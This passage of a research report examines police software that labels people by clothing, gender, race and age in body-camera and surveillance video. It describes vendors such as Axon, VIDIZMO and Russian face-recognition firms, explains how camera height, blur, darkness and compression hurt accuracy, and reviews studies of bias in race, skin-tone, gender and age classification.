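- gender
- the colours of upper and lower clothing
- whether the person has a hat, a backpack or a bag

One sample search is for a person with a white top, blue bottoms and a bag. The sheet lists no labels for age, race or skin tone. According to the sheet, searches take milliseconds, but it gives no figure for how many results are correct. Users can also save a description and get an alert when a match appears on any camera in a chosen area. Fusus therefore already offers the kind of live search that Veritone has promised for Track.

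It is less clear whether these searches cover body cameras. CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Axon product manager, lists body cameras among the sources that Fusus brings into a single view, but Fusus could display their video without labelling the people in it. According to the product sheet, the labelling runs on a device called FususCORE Elite, which an agency installs in its camera network to process video at the source. That arrangement suits fixed cameras on a building or street, but not a camera worn by an officer.

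According to the sheet, Fusus can take in video from "virtually any source". An agency could reasonably read that phrase as including or excluding body cameras, which the sheet doesn't mention. The best reading is that Axon documents attribute search for networked cameras but doesn't confirm that it works on body-camera streams. A department considering Fusus should ask Axon whether it does.

Fusus also lets a user upload a picture from outside the system. The software classifies the picture, then looks for matches in past video or monitors connected cameras for them. An officer could take a still of someone from a body-camera recording and use it to search the city's fixed cameras, even if the body-camera video itself could not be searched by attribute.

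### Axon Vision and Axon Body 5

Axon has since added event detection to Fusus. It announced Axon Vision in April 2026, according to SDM's *Axon Tackles Public Safety’s Data Overload With Three AI Tools* (2026). The software monitors live video for a fixed set of events, including fights, medical emergencies and unauthorised access, and sends alerts to staff for review.

Axon (2026) says Vision is designed to identify "activity, not individuals", and that it does not perform facial recognition or biometric identification. So Vision adds no new labels for a person's appearance. But it does direct staff to particular people. Because Vision is part of Fusus, an operator could then use the clothing and gender filters to look for the same person on other cameras.

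When Axon described Vision, it was still developing performance benchmarks for the product with its ethics council, so customers had a list of detectable events but no published evidence of how often the alerts were right. Axon's press release presents Vision as a way to cope with millions of CCTV cameras. It mentions body cameras as another source of too much footage, but not as an input to Vision.

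Axon announced the Axon Body 5 body camera on 24 October 2026. The company says it has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The Pro version has extra memory for running several AI tools at once. The announcement lists no feature for searching for people by clothing, gender or any other attribute. Axon presented the camera with Guardian, a set of safety alerts that includes one for possible conflicts.

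The new hardware could still allow the camera itself to label people during an encounter, since Axon says it built in capacity for future AI features. Axon would also have to decide to add attribute labels to the product.

The Pro version also has a second lens for scanning driving licences. Officers can use it to check for warrants in seconds, and the camera sends relevant information to Fusus. An operator who received a person's name this way and could see their clothes could search nearby cameras for the same clothes, already knowing who the person was. Axon did not say in its October announcement when the camera would be generally available.

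Axon also sells Smart Detection, which finds and highlights people in video evidence, according to the company's *Product Catalogue*. Finding people is the first step in detecting their attributes, but the catalogue entry mentions no labels beyond a person's presence.

### A race filter in a police evidence system

US police could still buy software that labels people by race after IBM withdrew its product. In April 2024, VIDIZMO (2024), a Virginia software company, added a feature called Facial Attribution to all its products, including the system it sells to police for storing evidence.

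VIDIZMO's manual *Face Attribute Prediction* describes software that finds faces in a video and assigns each one a gender, an age bracket and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino Hispanic. Users can then filter the faces by any of these labels. The manual suggests that police could do this when they have a description of a suspect's "supposed age, gender, or race".

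Two settings control which faces the software labels. The first is the confidence threshold for treating something in the picture as a face, which is 45 by default. The second determines which of those faces are good enough to label. Its default is 85, and it can be set from 70 to 90. By default, the software marks a face that scores 80 "Not Predicted", but it would assign that face a race if the second setting were lowered to 75.

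Neither setting measures how likely the race label is to be correct. An investigator can require clearer faces, but the software can still label them wrongly. VIDIZMO recommends keeping the default of 85 for the most accurate results and says a lower setting lets the software label blurry or partly hidden faces. It doesn't say how accurate the results are for any of the seven groups, at the default or a lower setting.

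The manual's police example mentions security, CCTV and dashcam footage. But VIDIZMO sells the evidence system as a way to handle the large volume of body-camera video, and advertises AI search for cases with hundreds of hours of it. Facial Attribution is part of the same system, so police can apply it to body-camera video. The company says more than 1,700 government facilities worldwide use the system, though some of these customers may never have turned on the race filter.

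At the launch, VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, acknowledged concerns about bias and said that "transparency and user consent are paramount". A company may be able to get consent when it analyses its own video meetings, another use VIDIZMO suggests, but a bystander in a police recording probably could not give it.

### Other camera makers and ethnicity software abroad

Makers of fixed surveillance cameras list similar attributes. Hanwha Vision has search filters for gender, age, upper and lower clothing, bags, masks and glasses. IQSIGHT's *IVA Pro Appearance* software detects hats, glasses and bags and records their colours.

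Motorola Solutions sells both body cameras and AI video analytics, so it could combine the two. It advertises its evidence software for redacting, transcribing and sharing recordings. Those functions are useful for body-camera video, but advertising them is not the same as claiming that police can search the video for people by gender or clothing.

Outside the United States, the best-documented ethnicity labels come from facial recognition companies in Russia. In 2021, the surveillance-industry publication IPVM found such labels in the technical guides or product descriptions of four firms that supplied the Russian government (*Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*). Neither IPVM nor the news agency Reuters could confirm that Russian police used the labels. The documents described facial recognition software, and none mentioned body cameras.

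The companies gave different explanations:

- AxxonSoft's guide listed "Mongoloid", "Negroid", "Caucasoid" and "East Indian". The company said it had included the feature inadvertently with other firms' software, and disabled it.
- NtechLab had a "race" feature in its integration guide. It said such tools help to avoid bias in facial recognition and that it had never delivered race recognition to customers.
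- Tevian used labels such as "Asian". It said the feature was not very popular and that it did not know which of its partners used it.
- VisionLabs offered "Indian", "Asian", "Black" and "White". It said the estimator helped it check facial recognition accuracy across races, and that it had never sold a licence for it.

AxxonSoft said its product used facial recognition from both Tevian and VisionLabs "that included ethnicity attributes". VisionLabs may well have sold no separate licence for its race estimator, but customers could still get the label through another company's product. A police department that wants to know which labels its software can assign would have to ask about every component, because the seller may not know.

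Tevian, unusually for a vendor, said its ethnicity labels had low precision, though it gave no figure. It considered the precision acceptable for finding suspects after a crime but far too low for alerting officers to members of ethnic minorities.

IPVM had earlier criticised Chinese manufacturers for work on skin-colour labels and on software to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

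### Documented, advertised and withdrawn

In the table, a feature is documented if a manual, product description or demonstration shows what it does. Marketing claims are promises for which the vendor has published no results.

| Product | Documented features | Marketing claims | No longer sold | Body-camera video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Intelligent Video Analytics | None on sale | None current | Search by skin tone, ethnicity, age, height, weight and clothing; withdrawn in 2019 | Yes, recorded |
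| Veritone Track | Search by gender, body size, hair, clothing and accessories; matching from an example | "Accurate timelines"; near-live use at protests; a live version | None known | Yes, recorded |
| Axon Fusus | Gender, clothing colours, hat, backpack, bag; live alerts | Video from "virtually any source" | None known | Displays it; attribute search unconfirmed |
| Axon Vision | Alerts for fights, medical emergencies and other events | Faster, more focused response | None known | Unconfirmed |
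| Axon Body 5 | Licence scanning (Pro version); announced, no release date | Capacity for future AI features | Not applicable | Records it; no attribute search announced |
| VIDIZMO Facial Attribution | Seven race labels, gender, age bracket | "Accurately identifying individuals" for police | None known | Yes, through its evidence system |
| AxxonSoft Face Intellect | Facial recognition | None on ethnicity | Four ethnicity labels; disabled in 2021 | Not mentioned |

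## How body-camera conditions affect accuracy

No public test appears to measure how accurately software labels people's clothing, build, gender, age or race in police body-camera video. The standard benchmarks use images from fixed surveillance cameras, and Jia and colleagues point out that the whole body sits in the centre of these images. An officer's chest is a much worse place for a camera. The camera's geometry and tests of other tasks on body-camera video, such as recognising actions or faces, give some idea of how much worse.

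### Chest height and wide-angle lenses

A camera on an officer's chest is about 1.3 metres above the ground, and the person in front of it may be within arm's reach or across the road. Height is the label most likely to suffer. If the camera is level, the top of a person's head appears above the middle of the picture by an amount proportional to

(H − h) / d

where H is the person's height, h is the camera's height and d is the distance between them. Someone 1.7 metres tall standing 1.6 metres away gives 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. Someone 1.9 metres tall at 2.4 metres gives 0.6/2.4, which is also 0.25. Their heads reach the same level in the picture, so the software needs to know the distance to tell which of them is taller. The point where the feet meet the ground is a good clue, but at close range the feet are often out of frame. Tilt adds to the error. If the officer leans by 5 degrees, the nearer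 person's head moves by about as much as 15 centimetres of extra height would move it.

Wide-angle lenses mainly affect how a person's build appears. A lens that keeps straight lines straight stretches people near the edge of the picture. At 45 degrees from the centre, a person looks about 40% wider for their height than in the middle. A typical fisheye lens makes the same person look about 10% narrower and bends straight lines. Software can correct for either distortion if it has the details of the lens.

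Camera angle hardly affects the colour of a jacket, but it does affect some other attributes. A low camera, for example, can miss a bald crown that a ceiling camera would record. Researchers have had some success in handling changes of viewpoint. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition in Video Surveillance Scenarios Based on View-attribute Attention Localization* (2021) describes a model that first estimates which way a person is facing, and shows examples where it detects glasses from both the front and the side. Those examples come from surveillance video rather than body cameras, and a few chosen pictures don't give an error rate.

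### Motion blur

When an officer turns, the whole picture blurs. The length of the blur in pixels is the turning speed multiplied by the exposure time and the number of pixels per degree.

When an officer turns quickly at night, motion blur can wipe out straps, glasses, logos and patterns, along with the facial detail that helps in estimating age. The main colour of a coat survives better, although it mixes with the background at the edges. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across 120 degrees, or 16 per degree, and the officer turns at 90 degrees a second. The blur is about 3 pixels long with a daylight exposure of 1/500 of a second, but 48 pixels with a night exposure of 1/30 of a second. A person 5 metres away is only about 90 pixels wide at the shoulders, and a backpack strap is about 9 pixels wide.

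Licence-plate tests provide some measured evidence, because recognising a plate, like labelling a person, depends on small details. Hans, Dugelay and colleagues ran a plate detector on video from a chest-mounted camera in 18 car parks (*Moving Forward with BWC*, 2025). The detector was reliable within 5 metres, but detection dropped sharply beyond 10 metres. Oblique angles, rapid camera movement, low light and glare also made detection worse, though the paper gives no separate figure for each.

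*Effects of Movement on Biometric Facial Recognition in Body-Worn Cameras* (Bryan, 2020), a Purdue University dissertation, examined how three changes to a single policing stance affected image quality and face matching. Bryan surveyed officers in 15 states, then filmed one person's face with a camera on an adjustable tripod, and then had officers wearing cameras film a stationary target. This design separates the officer's movement from that of the person being filmed, whereas ordinary police video combines the two. However, the study concerns face matching, and the technology has changed since 2020.

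### Darkness and flashing lights

In low light, a camera has to either use a longer exposure, which adds blur, or amplify a weak signal, which adds speckle. Low light affects colour labels most. Navy, black and dark green become hard to tell apart, and dark hair merges with a dark background.

Flashing police lights change the apparent colour of clothing. A white T-shirt looks red under red light and blue under blue light, and a red hoodie can look almost black under blue light. Software that samples one or two frames a second may record any of these colours, and averaging the frames may not recover the true one.

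Some cameras switch to infrared in the dark. The footage then has no ordinary colour, so software can't pick out a red hoodie by its colour. Brightness can also mislead, because some fabrics that look black to the eye reflect infrared strongly and appear pale.

Poor visibility is common in real police footage. For *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 428 ten-second segments from 15 Rochester police recordings. In 19% of the segments, the picture was too dark, blurred or blocked for them to tell whether the officer was indoors, outdoors or in a car. In the other Rochester study, by Keita and colleagues, one annotator could not assess 34 of 500 half-minute segments (about 7%), and the other could not assess 23 (about 5%). Longer segments are more likely to include a clear view, which may explain part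 of the difference.

Srbinovska and colleagues' annotators saw fast, irregular motion in a third of the low-visibility stretches (27 of 82), but in fewer than a tenth of those in any other setting. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a struggle shakes the camera and can push a body or sleeve against the lens. Labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for people in physical confrontations with the police.

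### People partly out of frame

Officers are often taught to stand a short distance from a suspect to have time to react. In *FALEB*, a set of body-camera videos from EURECOM, a French research institute, and UPNM, a Malaysian university, volunteers stood 5 to 6 feet from a camera worn in the middle of the chest. The face recordings show them from head to torso. Such a view leaves out trousers, skirts and shoes, perhaps for the whole conversation. It also hides a backpack, apart from its straps, because the person is facing the officer.

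Resizing can make this worse, because the standard crop is twice as high as it is wide. A head-to-waist crop 0.9 metres high and 0.6 metres wide would be stretched vertically by a third, which makes the person look thinner. The waist also ends up where the shoes were in the training images, so the model may classify a jacket hem as footwear. Adding a blank border below the waist avoids the stretching but doesn't restore the missing legs.

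A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish "no backpack" from "back not visible". Srbinovska and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for insufficient evidence so that they would not have to guess. Attribute software could do the same, so that investigators would know which people it could not check.

Software, however accurate, cannot label people who never enter the frame. A body camera points where the officer's chest points, so it can miss people the officer sees by turning their head. *The eyes have it* (2024), a study of officers' visual search during a use-of-force response, notes that body cameras may fail to capture the entire interaction.

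### Compression

Uncompressed colour video at the setting used for FALEB, 2,304 by 1,296 pixels and 30 frames a second, would take up nearly a terabyte an hour. Axon's archive averages roughly 2 gigabytes an hour, based on ProPublica's figures. A camera has to discard or predict more than 99% of the data to get close to that.

Video formats usually store colour in less detail than brightness, often with one colour value for every four pixels. A plain red coat still looks red, but a thin red stripe or a small badge can fade into whatever surrounds it. Compression also smooths away fine texture, which blurs checks, logos and stubble. Video formats save space by reusing parts of earlier frames, but this works badly when the whole picture is moving, so quality tends to drop when an officer starts to run.

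No test in this report isolates the effect of compression on body-camera video. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) offers the nearest comparison, testing AI systems on 27 published UK recordings. The researchers removed every segment with a broadcaster's logo or captions, but the systems still scored 9 to 12 points lower on the three recordings released with such overlays than on the 22 released as plain body-camera video. Compression by the publisher may be one reason, but cuts or harder incidents may also have lowered the scores. A department can avoid any loss from such compression or cuts by searching its original files instead of copies made for release.

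### How well AI recognises actions on police video

The largest recent test is EgoPolice, which Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues released in July 2026. It draws on 185 hours of published video from police in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, DC. Princeton Engineering reports that 33 students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute. They noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. The researchers tested 12 models on classifying the action and on answering multiple-choice questions.

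The best and worst models' scores mentioned earlier, 77% and 11%, are from the one-minute clips. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had difficulty recognising a drawn weapon. Olga Russakovsky, the lead researcher, blames training video that is staged, well lit and clear, whereas police footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Jihoon Chung, one of the two first authors, said that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for deployment. That standard is sensible for software whose output nobody checks, but much less accurate software can still help a reviewer choose which clips to watch first.

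EgoPolice tests how well models recognize actions, not personal attributes, and it covered no commercial police products, so it is indirect evidence about attribute labels. Blur and blocked views make both tasks harder, but a model may need only one clear frame to identify a hat, whereas an action can take several seconds to unfold. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, are also no longer current.

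Srbinovska and colleagues tested much simpler software on their Rochester footage. They used a fixed CLIP model to turn frames into features, then trained small classifiers on the annotators' labels and held out whole videos for testing. The best classifier identified the setting correctly 78.75% of the time. Its most common mistake was labelling low-visibility stretches "outdoor".

The best accuracy for labelling activity was 88.33%, but no version detected any foot pursuits. About 81% of the labelled stretches of footage were routine, so a program that always answered "routine" would have scored nearly as well. The software's low-confidence answers were often for stretches that people also found hard, which is encouraging because the software could set aside many of its doubtful cases.

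Mustafa and Husain's November 2026 test included newer models. It used 27 recordings from 16 UK forces, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to find 16 types of event, such as a Taser use or a roadside search, and mark when each one happened. The test scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 100 is perfect. The researchers' own hybrid system scored 63.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.6.

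| Recordings | Number | Hybrid system | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 12 | 58.9 | 50.4 |
| Over 5 minutes | 7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| Mostly shouting or crowd noise | 3 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

An AI judge found no support in the recording for between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events. These figures are not comparable with EgoPolice's 77%, because the systems had to find the right moment as well as the right action. The set of videos is small and full of severe incidents, and some of the videos may have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, so later models may do better.

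Sound probably helped, since the system's score fell from 63.1 to 56.5 when Mustafa and Husain removed its audio component. Shouted commands can reveal an arrest that the camera barely shows. Attribute labels, such as shoe colour, have to rely almost entirely on the picture because shouted commands seldom mention those details.

### Faces recorded with body cameras

Face datasets come closer to attribute detection in one respect, because they test what software can tell about a person from body-camera images. Almadan, Krishnan and Rattani (2020) built an early one, BWCFace, with 178,000 face images of 132 people. Hans, Dugelay and Mohd Isa report in *Seeing through Wearables* (2025) that only two of those people appeared in the dark. They recorded 97 volunteers indoors, outdoors and in darkness as part of FALEB.

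Hans and colleagues trained face-recognition models on 20 of the volunteers. When training and testing used the same setting, the models identified the right person 95% to 99% of the time. When models were trained on indoor images and tested on outdoor ones, or the reverse, accuracy was between about 73% and 88%. The higher scores are partly due to the similarity of the pictures, since the training and testing frames came from the same short recordings.

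Infrared affected some models more than others. After training on both ordinary and infrared images, the best model scored 96.6% on ordinary images and 93.4% on infrared ones, but another fell from 94.3% to 80.5%. All these results are optimistic for police work because the volunteers stood close to the camera and talked to it, and the researchers discarded frames that weren't sharp enough.

### The closest evidence on personal attributes

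In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Axon, had AI models describe police video. The descriptions can include people's clothing. The researchers chose 359 one-minute clips with plenty of action from 40 recordings published by Chicago's police oversight office, and gave the models one frame per second.

Human checkers found that 86% of the statements in Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-pass descriptions agreed with a reference list of what the video showed. The descriptions included only about half of the visual details on the list. Asking the model follow-up questions about each clip raised accuracy to as much as 91% in one version of the system and coverage of visual details to as much as 63% in another.

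Among the remaining errors, Gupta and colleagues single out physical attributes that the software assigned wrongly. They attribute mistakes in recognising objects to odd camera angles and to objects cut off by the edge of the picture. In one night-time clip, different versions miscounted the officers or misidentified which of them were using torches. The same kind of confusion could lead the software to assign one person's red jacket to someone else. The study has no separate score for clothing, gender or any other personal label, so the 86% does not measure the accuracy of attribute search.

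Other body-camera research has different aims, such as modelling how community members judge respect (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026, *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*). Hans and colleagues used the FALEB recordings, in which volunteers acted out happiness, anger and sadness, to test whether software could identify the volunteers rather than recognise their expressions.

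Mustafa and Husain chose not to label anyone's apparent race, ethnicity, gender or age. They acknowledge that this protects the privacy of people who never agreed to the analysis but prevents anyone from checking whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

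## Labels for race, skin tone, gender and age

For most people, self-description, official records and an onlooker's impression match on race and gender. When they differ, the same software on the same footage has a different error rate depending on which of the three its labels are checked against.

Suppose software labels 100 people by race, and its labels match onlookers' labels for 95 of them, while the onlookers' labels match the people's own for 85. The software's labels then match the people's own for 80 to 90 of them. Its vendor can truthfully report a 5% error rate, even though as many as 20 people would reject their label.

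Official records of race are not always an independent check, because the recorded race may be another onlooker's impression. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of volunteers who had stated their own race, and mugshots from a government dataset in which someone else had assigned it.

Whether to check a label against how a person looks to others or how they describe themselves depends on the use. An investigator with a witness's description wants to find people whom that witness would describe the same way. Someone studying whether officers treat racial groups differently may also want labels that match how people look to others, since officers act on what they see. But a person who complains that software mislabelled them usually means that the label contradicted their own description of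 themselves.

Onlookers also disagree with one another, more about some labels than others. Two annotators labeled *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of computer-generated faces. Both matched the intended gender and age for every face, but one matched the intended race for 93% of faces and the other for 90.5%. This is close to a best case, because the makers designed each face to look like a member of its category.

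### Skin tone and the light that falls on it

Skin tone cannot stand in for race. People who describe themselves as Black vary widely in skin tone, and many South Asians have darker skin than some of them.

Measuring skin tone from video is hard because a camera records roughly the product of the light falling on the skin and the share of that light the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 20% of the light looks as bright as skin that reflects 40% under a lamp half as strong. Software can't tell the two apart without information about the lighting, and video of a street at night has no reference card to provide it.

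Howard and colleagues pressed a calibrated colour meter against both cheeks of 345 volunteers to get a true reading of skin lightness under the meter's own lamps, then compared it with the lightness of the same people's faces in photographs. Some of the photographs were taken with nine devices on the same day, in the same room, under standard office lighting. Estimates for one person still varied significantly from picture to picture. They became more consistent only when the researchers controlled the camera, background and surroundings more tightly, and body-camera footage is recorded without those controls.

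Many studies classify skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale instead of measuring it with a meter. Dermatologists introduced the scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, and added two types for darker skin in 1988. It now runs from type 1, the lightest, to type 6, and doctors are supposed to assign a type by asking how the skin reacts to sun. When Howard and colleagues gave their volunteers the standard survey, the answers were more closely related to self-reported race than to measured skin lightness. A "type 5" label may therefore partly reflect race, even if readers take it for a measurement of skin colour.

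*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested how well four AI models classify Fitzpatrick skin type from images of people who had recorded videos for research. The test counted an answer as correct if it was within one type. With equal numbers of each type, a model that always answers "3" is marked correct for types 2, 3 and 4 and so scores 50%. On one of the two datasets, Qwen 2.5 Omni answered "3" for 99.8% of the images, scored 50.0%, and was wrong about every person of type 1, 5 or 6.

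Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better, at 90.4% on the older dataset and 87.8% on the newer one, helped by a test that accepted answers one skin type off. In the newer dataset, it labeled 86% of the people of type 5 as type 4. Those near misses would be errors in a police search for a single skin type. The model also never used type 1 in either dataset. These figures describe 2025 technology, and Google has since released stronger models.

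### Whose racial categories?

Software that labels race learns its categories from annotators, who usually look at a face and pick from a list. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether classifiers learn the same categories from different groups of annotators. They trained one classifier on each of four face datasets that all used the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, then had every classifier label the faces in all four datasets.

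The classifiers reproduced the labels of their own datasets for 81% to 93% of new faces. On the other three datasets, their average accuracy was 72% to 81%. The classifier with the largest drop was trained on pictures of only 800 people, so part of the gap could come from faces unlike any in its training data.

To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, despite having much less training data. This suggests that the datasets use conflicting rules about who belongs in a category. The disagreements also clustered on particular people, to whom different classifiers assigned different races in photo after photo.

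Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no greater than chance. Average agreement was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

The researchers then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers' labels agreed almost perfectly for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less for Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochis (0.35), a people of western South Asia. Each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, so the figures are rough, but the differences are large. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes. They think the high agreement about Black faces reflects a narrow idea of who counts as Black, which leads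 to less agreement about Ethiopian faces.

A longer list of race categories only partly helps. VIDIZMO's seven labels include Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic, which the four shared categories leave out, but each face still gets only one label, so someone with a Black parent and a White parent has no correct option. The categories can also be too broad to tell police what they want to know. AxxonSoft told IPVM that its built-in race software could not distinguish Central Asian migrants from local citizens of Russia, and Tevian called its own categories too broad for profiling.

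Annotators' judgements of race also depend on more than the face. Khan and Fu cite research in which observers' own identity affected how they classified others, and signs of education changed the race they perceived. Clothing can be one of those signs, so software trained on these judgements may learn to label race partly from a suit or a work jacket.

### Gender Shades and later tests

The best-known audit of demographic labels is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected 1,270 photographs of officials from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa and balanced the set by gender and skin type, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). They ran the photographs through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++.

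*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports that three classifiers mislabeled up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of light-skinned men. All three did worst on dark-skinned women. Two did best on light-skinned men and the third on dark-skinned men, so dark skin alone did not predict an error.

Gender Shades reported results for each combination of gender and skin type, which earlier tests usually had not. Suppose a service mislabels 34% of dark-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, its error rate is 17.5% for women, 17.5% for people with dark skin and about 9% overall. A reader could not tell from these figures that the service mislabels about a third of dark-skinned women. *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) notes that Buolamwini warned against assuming that results for one group hold for another.

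The study's skin types are a weakness because people assigned them by looking at the photographs, without a meter or the medical survey. The photographs of dark- and light-skinned people also came largely from different continents, so hair, facial features and photographic conditions could differ along with skin. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) set out to separate such causes. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) summarises experiments by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type has a minimal effect on the classifier's decision.

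That conclusion doesn't change the fact that women from the African parliaments got wrong labels far more often. It does suggest that brightening the pictures would not fix the problem. Training on equal numbers of images may not fix it either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) reports that the Pew Research Center trained several gender classifiers on equal numbers of women and men, and every one was still more accurate for one gender than the other.

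Recent models make fewer gender errors on clear faces. In Elobaid's tests, three of the four models labelled gender correctly for 94% to 99% of people. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, scored 95.4% on one dataset and 48.8% on the other, which is no better than chance. Both datasets contain images of people who recorded themselves for research, so Phi-4's accuracy on one set of images did not predict its accuracy even on a similar set.

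Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled 7 of 120 women and 1 of 120 men in the older dataset. In the newer one, it did slightly worse on men than on women. With so few errors, neither gap means much. More importantly, Elobaid gives no separate gender scores for dark-skinned women. If they made up a quarter of a sample and accounted for every mistake, an overall error rate of 3% would mean a 12% error rate for them. The tests therefore do not establish whether the gap reported in Gender Shades has closed.

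General-purpose models can also fail on questions that look easy. In one example from *FaceXBench* (2025), GPT-4o answered that neither of two people in their twenties was likely to be in that age group. The example is one of a handful of selected failures, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

Vision-language models accept any question, so they can label a face with personality traits as well as demographics. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) put questions about such traits to five small models and measured how strongly they leaned towards "yes". The models tended to link negative traits with darker skin and positive traits with lighter skin. They also linked more negative traits with men. An investigator who searches for a "dangerous-looking person" could therefore get results skewed by skin tone. The leading models are far larger and may behave differently.

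### People whom two labels do not fit

Judged against how people describe themselves, a gender classifier with only the labels "male" and "female" is wrong about every non-binary person. Better cameras or training data would not change this. If 10 of 1,000 people are non-binary, the highest possible accuracy is 99%, and a system that a vendor reports as 98% accurate may mislabel all ten.

In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues tested gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photographs grouped by gender hashtag, counting how often each service gave the matching label. According to *Fairness through Feedback*, the services did consistently worse on transgender people than on others, and could not classify non-binary people at all. One of the two available labels was correct for transgender men and women, so the errors on them came from inferring gender from appearance.

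A third label, such as "non-binary", would not solve this, because non-binary people have no particular appearance that software could learn. An "unknown" label would presumably go to people the software couldn't classify confidently, many of whom are women with short hair or men with long hair. *Fairness through Feedback* treats gender as something that people determine for themselves, and proposes letting them correct the system. That could work at a kiosk or in an app, but bystanders in police footage can't correct a label they don't know about.

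When labels are judged against an onlooker's impression, labeling a transgender man female may count as correct if most onlookers would do the same. The label can help an investigator whose witness described a woman. It fails when the witness knew him as a man, or when an officer treats it as a fact about his identity.

### Age, and the years around 18

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test of age-estimation software. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on millions of government photographs of people whose ages it knows. NIST found in 2014 that the best algorithm had a mean error of 4.3 years on a set of visa photographs. By 2024, the best mean error on the same photographs had fallen to 3.1 years (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, 2024).

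The updated results from August 2025 cover 33 algorithms. The table's mean errors are for people aged 18 to 24. The application photos come from immigration offices, and the border photos come from webcams at US border crossings. The last three columns give the share of 17-year-olds in the application photos whose age the software estimated as 25 or older.

| Algorithm | Mean error, application photos | Mean error, border photos | All 17-year-olds | Women born in East Africa | Men born in Eastern Europe |
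|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.4% | 7% | 0% |
| Cognitec | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.7% | 8% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, second version | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.8% | 17% | 0% |
| Yoti, third version | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | 6.7% | 11% | 0.6% |
| ROC, second version | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.8% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 5.7 years | 52.2% | 39% | 44% |

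The choice of vendor matters most, but with the better algorithms, young women from East Africa are much more likely than young men from Eastern Europe to pass for adults of 25. NIST used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a set of slides on the same evaluation, reports that the lowest mean errors for people aged 14 to 30 were 1.8 years for East European men and 3.3 years for East African women.

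Errors in estimating age also grow as people get older. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for infants and 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. Elobaid found that accuracy fell more steeply in three smaller AI models, which came within five years of the true age for only 8% to 32% of people over 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 40%.

An algorithm that estimates age with a mean error of 2.5 years is close to guessing when it labels someone within a year of 18 as "under 18" or "adult". If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, it will judge about 37% of people on their seventeenth birthday to be 18 or older, and about 37% of people on their nineteenth birthday to be under 18.

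Shops allow for such errors by setting the threshold above the legal age. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, software admits anyone it judges to be at least 25, and everyone else has to show identification. If errors followed a bell curve, an algorithm with a mean error of 2.5 years would pass fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds. Cognitec's algorithm had that mean error but passed 2.7%, so large overestimates are more common than the average error suggests. Police can't follow the rest of this policy with recorded footage, because they can't ask the people in it for identification.

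The software has improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest Challenge 25 error rate of 1.7% in May 2026 and shrinking differences between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February a new ROC algorithm had the lowest mean error yet for South Asian women, 2.5 years. With an error of that size, the software still can't reliably tell whether someone close to 18 is an adult.

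Having many frames of one person helps less than it might seem. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers. The age estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, varied more when he talked or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Averaging the frames would smooth out much of the variation.

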